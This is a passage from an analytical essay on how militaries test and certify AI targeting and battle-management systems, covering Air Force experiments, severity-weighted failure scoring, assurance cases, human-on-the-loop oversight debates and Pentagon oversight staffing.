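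The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's and says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, about three of every ten options would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each option, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human team spent on its three options.

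The third experiment, in September 2025, involved more complex plans, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Evaluators judged whether each plan was viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool scored 97% and typically took under a minute, while people scored 48% and took around 19 minutes.

The 97% is the score of the best of seven teams' tools, and the top score tends to overstate the winner's reliability. Suppose seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, with an 80% chance of getting each plan right. Luck alone would raise the best tool's score to about 89% on average. Testing the winner again on new problems would remove this bias.

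The human score probably understates what the same people can do in their usual jobs. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said it deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the systems that participants normally use. War also presents people with unfamiliar problems, so the comparison is still useful, but it doesn't measure how well experienced staff do routine work.

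Preparation also helped the winning tool. Its developers had reorganised the data and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, whereas people often forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages. An army would have to repeat that preparation whenever the data changed.

In the second experiment, the software chose an infrared weapon under cloud. The third experiment did not fully simulate weather, and organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the software would no longer make this mistake.

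The tools also performed only one of the 13 steps the Air Force uses to develop a plan. If software performed each of the 13 steps with 97% reliability and errors were independent, about a third of plans would contain at least one error. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The scores also don't measure how often staff and machines fail as a team, because they compare plans by machines with plans by people. To estimate the team's reliability, the Air Force would have to count the invalid machine plans that staff approve and the valid ones they reject. One participant told Henley that some outputs were about "80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. Growing trust could help staff work faster, but it could also lead them to catch a smaller share of the invalid plans.

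*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in one of the further experiments the Air Force ran in 2026. Speed alone is not evidence of reliability, because faster decisions could give staff more time to check plans or lead commanders to demand more plans.

### Weighting failures by severity

The comparison also depends on how many lost targets officials consider as bad as one wrong strike. Suppose three versions of the drone system produce the results of the three invented operators described earlier, who differed in how readily they vetoed. The table gives failures per 1,000 nominations, and a lower score is better:

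| Version | Wrong strikes | Lost targets | All failures equal | Wrong strike counts 6 times | Wrong strike counts 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: few vetoes | 20 | 10 | 30 | 130 | 1,010 |
| B: running example | 10 | 38 | 48 | 98 | 538 |
| C: many vetoes | 5 | 95 | 100 | 125 | 345 |

If all failures count equally, A is the best and C the worst. With a weight of 50 for a wrong strike, the order reverses. B is the best at any weight between 2.8 and 11.4. More trials would make the counts more accurate, but officials would still have to decide which weight to use.

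Heavy weights also make the scores less certain, because most of each score then comes from a few rare events. At a weight of 50, B and C differ by 193 points, and the standard error of that difference is about the same. Testers would need around 4,000 nominations of each version for a difference of this size to be twice its standard error.

Officials could instead set a maximum rate of wrong strikes and choose the version that loses the fewest targets without exceeding it. With a maximum of 1%, they would choose B. Setting the maximum still requires a value judgement, but a commander may find it easier to defend than a figure for how many escaped launchers are as bad as one dead civilian.

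Both methods still need the separate grades of harm, because B would be better than C if B's ten wrong strikes hit empty sheds and C's five hit families.

### Certifying one task at a time

Officials can approve a weapon for some uses before others. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists this approach, called task-based certification, among its methods. It works like a pilot's ratings, which allow a person to fly some aircraft in some conditions. Officials might certify the drones to search roads for launchers by day, with up to six drones per operator, and wait to certify them for night searches until testers have more data.

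A system can pass a test of each task separately and still fail when it has to do several together. A drone that recognises launchers and avoids power lines in separate trials might not have enough computing power to do both at once. Testers therefore need some trials of whole missions, including switches between tasks.

The guidebook also lists human performance standards, which are benchmarks based on people doing comparable work. If the army requires a human scout to identify 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, it could require the same of the drones. Officials already understand such standards, which are less arbitrary than a number that engineers choose.

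A drone might score 95 out of 100 on an exam and still mistake a picture of a launcher on a billboard for a real launcher. An exam for human scouts doesn't need to test for this mistake because its designers can assume that people have common sense.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. Its authors divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or a document. For the drones, the main claim might be that wrong strikes follow no more than 2% of nominations in the certified task. An invented case could rest on four smaller claims:

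| Claim | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 6% of nominations are wrong | Trials on images that the developers never saw | The error rate in other kinds of scene |
| Operators catch at least 70% of wrong nominations | Seeded errors in simulator sessions | The effects of fear and long-term fatigue |
| The simulator is accurate enough for this task | Matched live trials | Rare failures and enemy surprises |
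| Units will use the tested software within the tested limits | Version records, training and orders | Whether units respect the limits in an emergency |

If the first two claims are true, at most 1.8% of nominations lead to wrong strikes (0.06 × 0.30). The other two claims are reasons to expect the same result in service. An official can see from the table where the argument is weakest and which trial to pay for next.

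Confidence in the whole argument is lower than confidence in its parts. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 19% if they are independent, and could be as high as 20% otherwise. The argument may also be missing an important claim, and nobody can calculate the chance of that from the document.

Assurance cases can also turn into paperwork that justifies a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. A sensible precaution is to pay an independent team to look for ways the main claim could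 be false.

### Whether oversight can justify fielding

Critics doubt that human supervisors will catch errors in war at the rate such arguments assume. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, argues that human-on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions because automation bias, short decision times and machine speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It also argues that machine-learning systems can be wrong with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that operators cannot be relied on to notice in time.

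Similarly, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that even technically reliable software for recommending targets can contribute to wrong strikes if its users trust it too much.

Taken to its conclusion, this argument means that a catch rate from a trial cannot justify fielding, because the real rate might be close to zero. Neither source goes that far, and both make proposals that assume good tests provide useful evidence. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a record of tests and known failure modes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing, including under time pressure.

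Those who share Wood's view can reply that testing the operator and machine together will reveal poor oversight as a low catch rate. They can also point out that people make mistakes under pressure without autonomous weapons, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If stress makes performance worse with or without such weapons, it is not by itself a reason to go without them. The evidence for automation bias is also mixed, since the experiments with Israeli military personnel found none.

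Critics can answer that a user in a trial is not the same as a frightened, exhausted user in combat, so Wood's standard requires data that armies lack. The size of the force also matters, because a new decoy could fool every drone with the same software on the same day, while human crews tend to make different mistakes at different times.

The result of the invented crew comparison depends heavily on how many wrong nominations operators catch. If they catch 80%, about 1.1% of the drones' strikes are wrong, compared with 2% for the crew working alone. If they catch none, 5.2% are wrong. The drones do better as long as operators catch more than about 63% and nothing else changes. But combat would affect a crew working alone too. If stress doubled that crew's share of wrong strikes to 4%, the drones' operators would need to catch only about 24% of wrong nominations to match it.

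The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much each rate would change in war. Trials with tired operators and heavy workloads can narrow that disagreement. If the drones are better even at the lowest plausible catch rate, the case for fielding them doesn't depend on which side is right about oversight. If they are better only at the catch rate measured in a simulator under calm conditions, officials should restrict their use or wait to field them.

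ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. The minimum would help only if the operator were free to use the time. In the earlier queue model with ten drones, about 61% of requests wait longer than five seconds before the operator starts on them. If the drones fired unless stopped, the five seconds would usually run out before the operator had looked at the request. A rule that started the clock when the operator opened the nomination would work better, but it would not prevent every mistake. The operator in the invented trial record had the nomination on screen for 8.2 seconds and still approved a strike on a farm truck.

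### Who checks the evidence in the Pentagon

Officials who rely on a reliability claim need someone other than the developer to check it. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. As of February 2026, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. Its central AI office writes the guidance on "Responsible AI", which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy, and the services and agencies carry out that guidance. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing in this arrangement.

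The same report contains the survey of ten AI projects mentioned earlier, which GAO ran from June to August 2025. Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks and four said theirs had not, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Those four offices may not have looked for risks yet, so their answers don't show that their projects are safer. Four respondents also said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles.

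Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force, in its response, described commercial partners' models as lacking transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This matters for the drones' assurance case because testers cannot show that their test images are new to a model without knowing what data it was trained on. The survey covered procedures rather than failure rates, so it cannot show whether any of the ten systems is reliable.

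The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to hire more staff during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

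Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than accepting imperfect systems. Soldiers may indeed die using a worse weapon while testers collect data. Officials can weigh that risk against the risk of fielding the new weapon only if they have a credible estimate of how often it fails, so they still need independent tests.

DOT&E, the operational test office, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46 people, roughly half its previous size, and called some of its functions redundant. Its size may have changed since then. A smaller office has fewer people to review test plans and catch errors, such as a contractor treating 1,200 decisions by 20 operators as independent. It doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials, because the armed services run most operational tests themselves.
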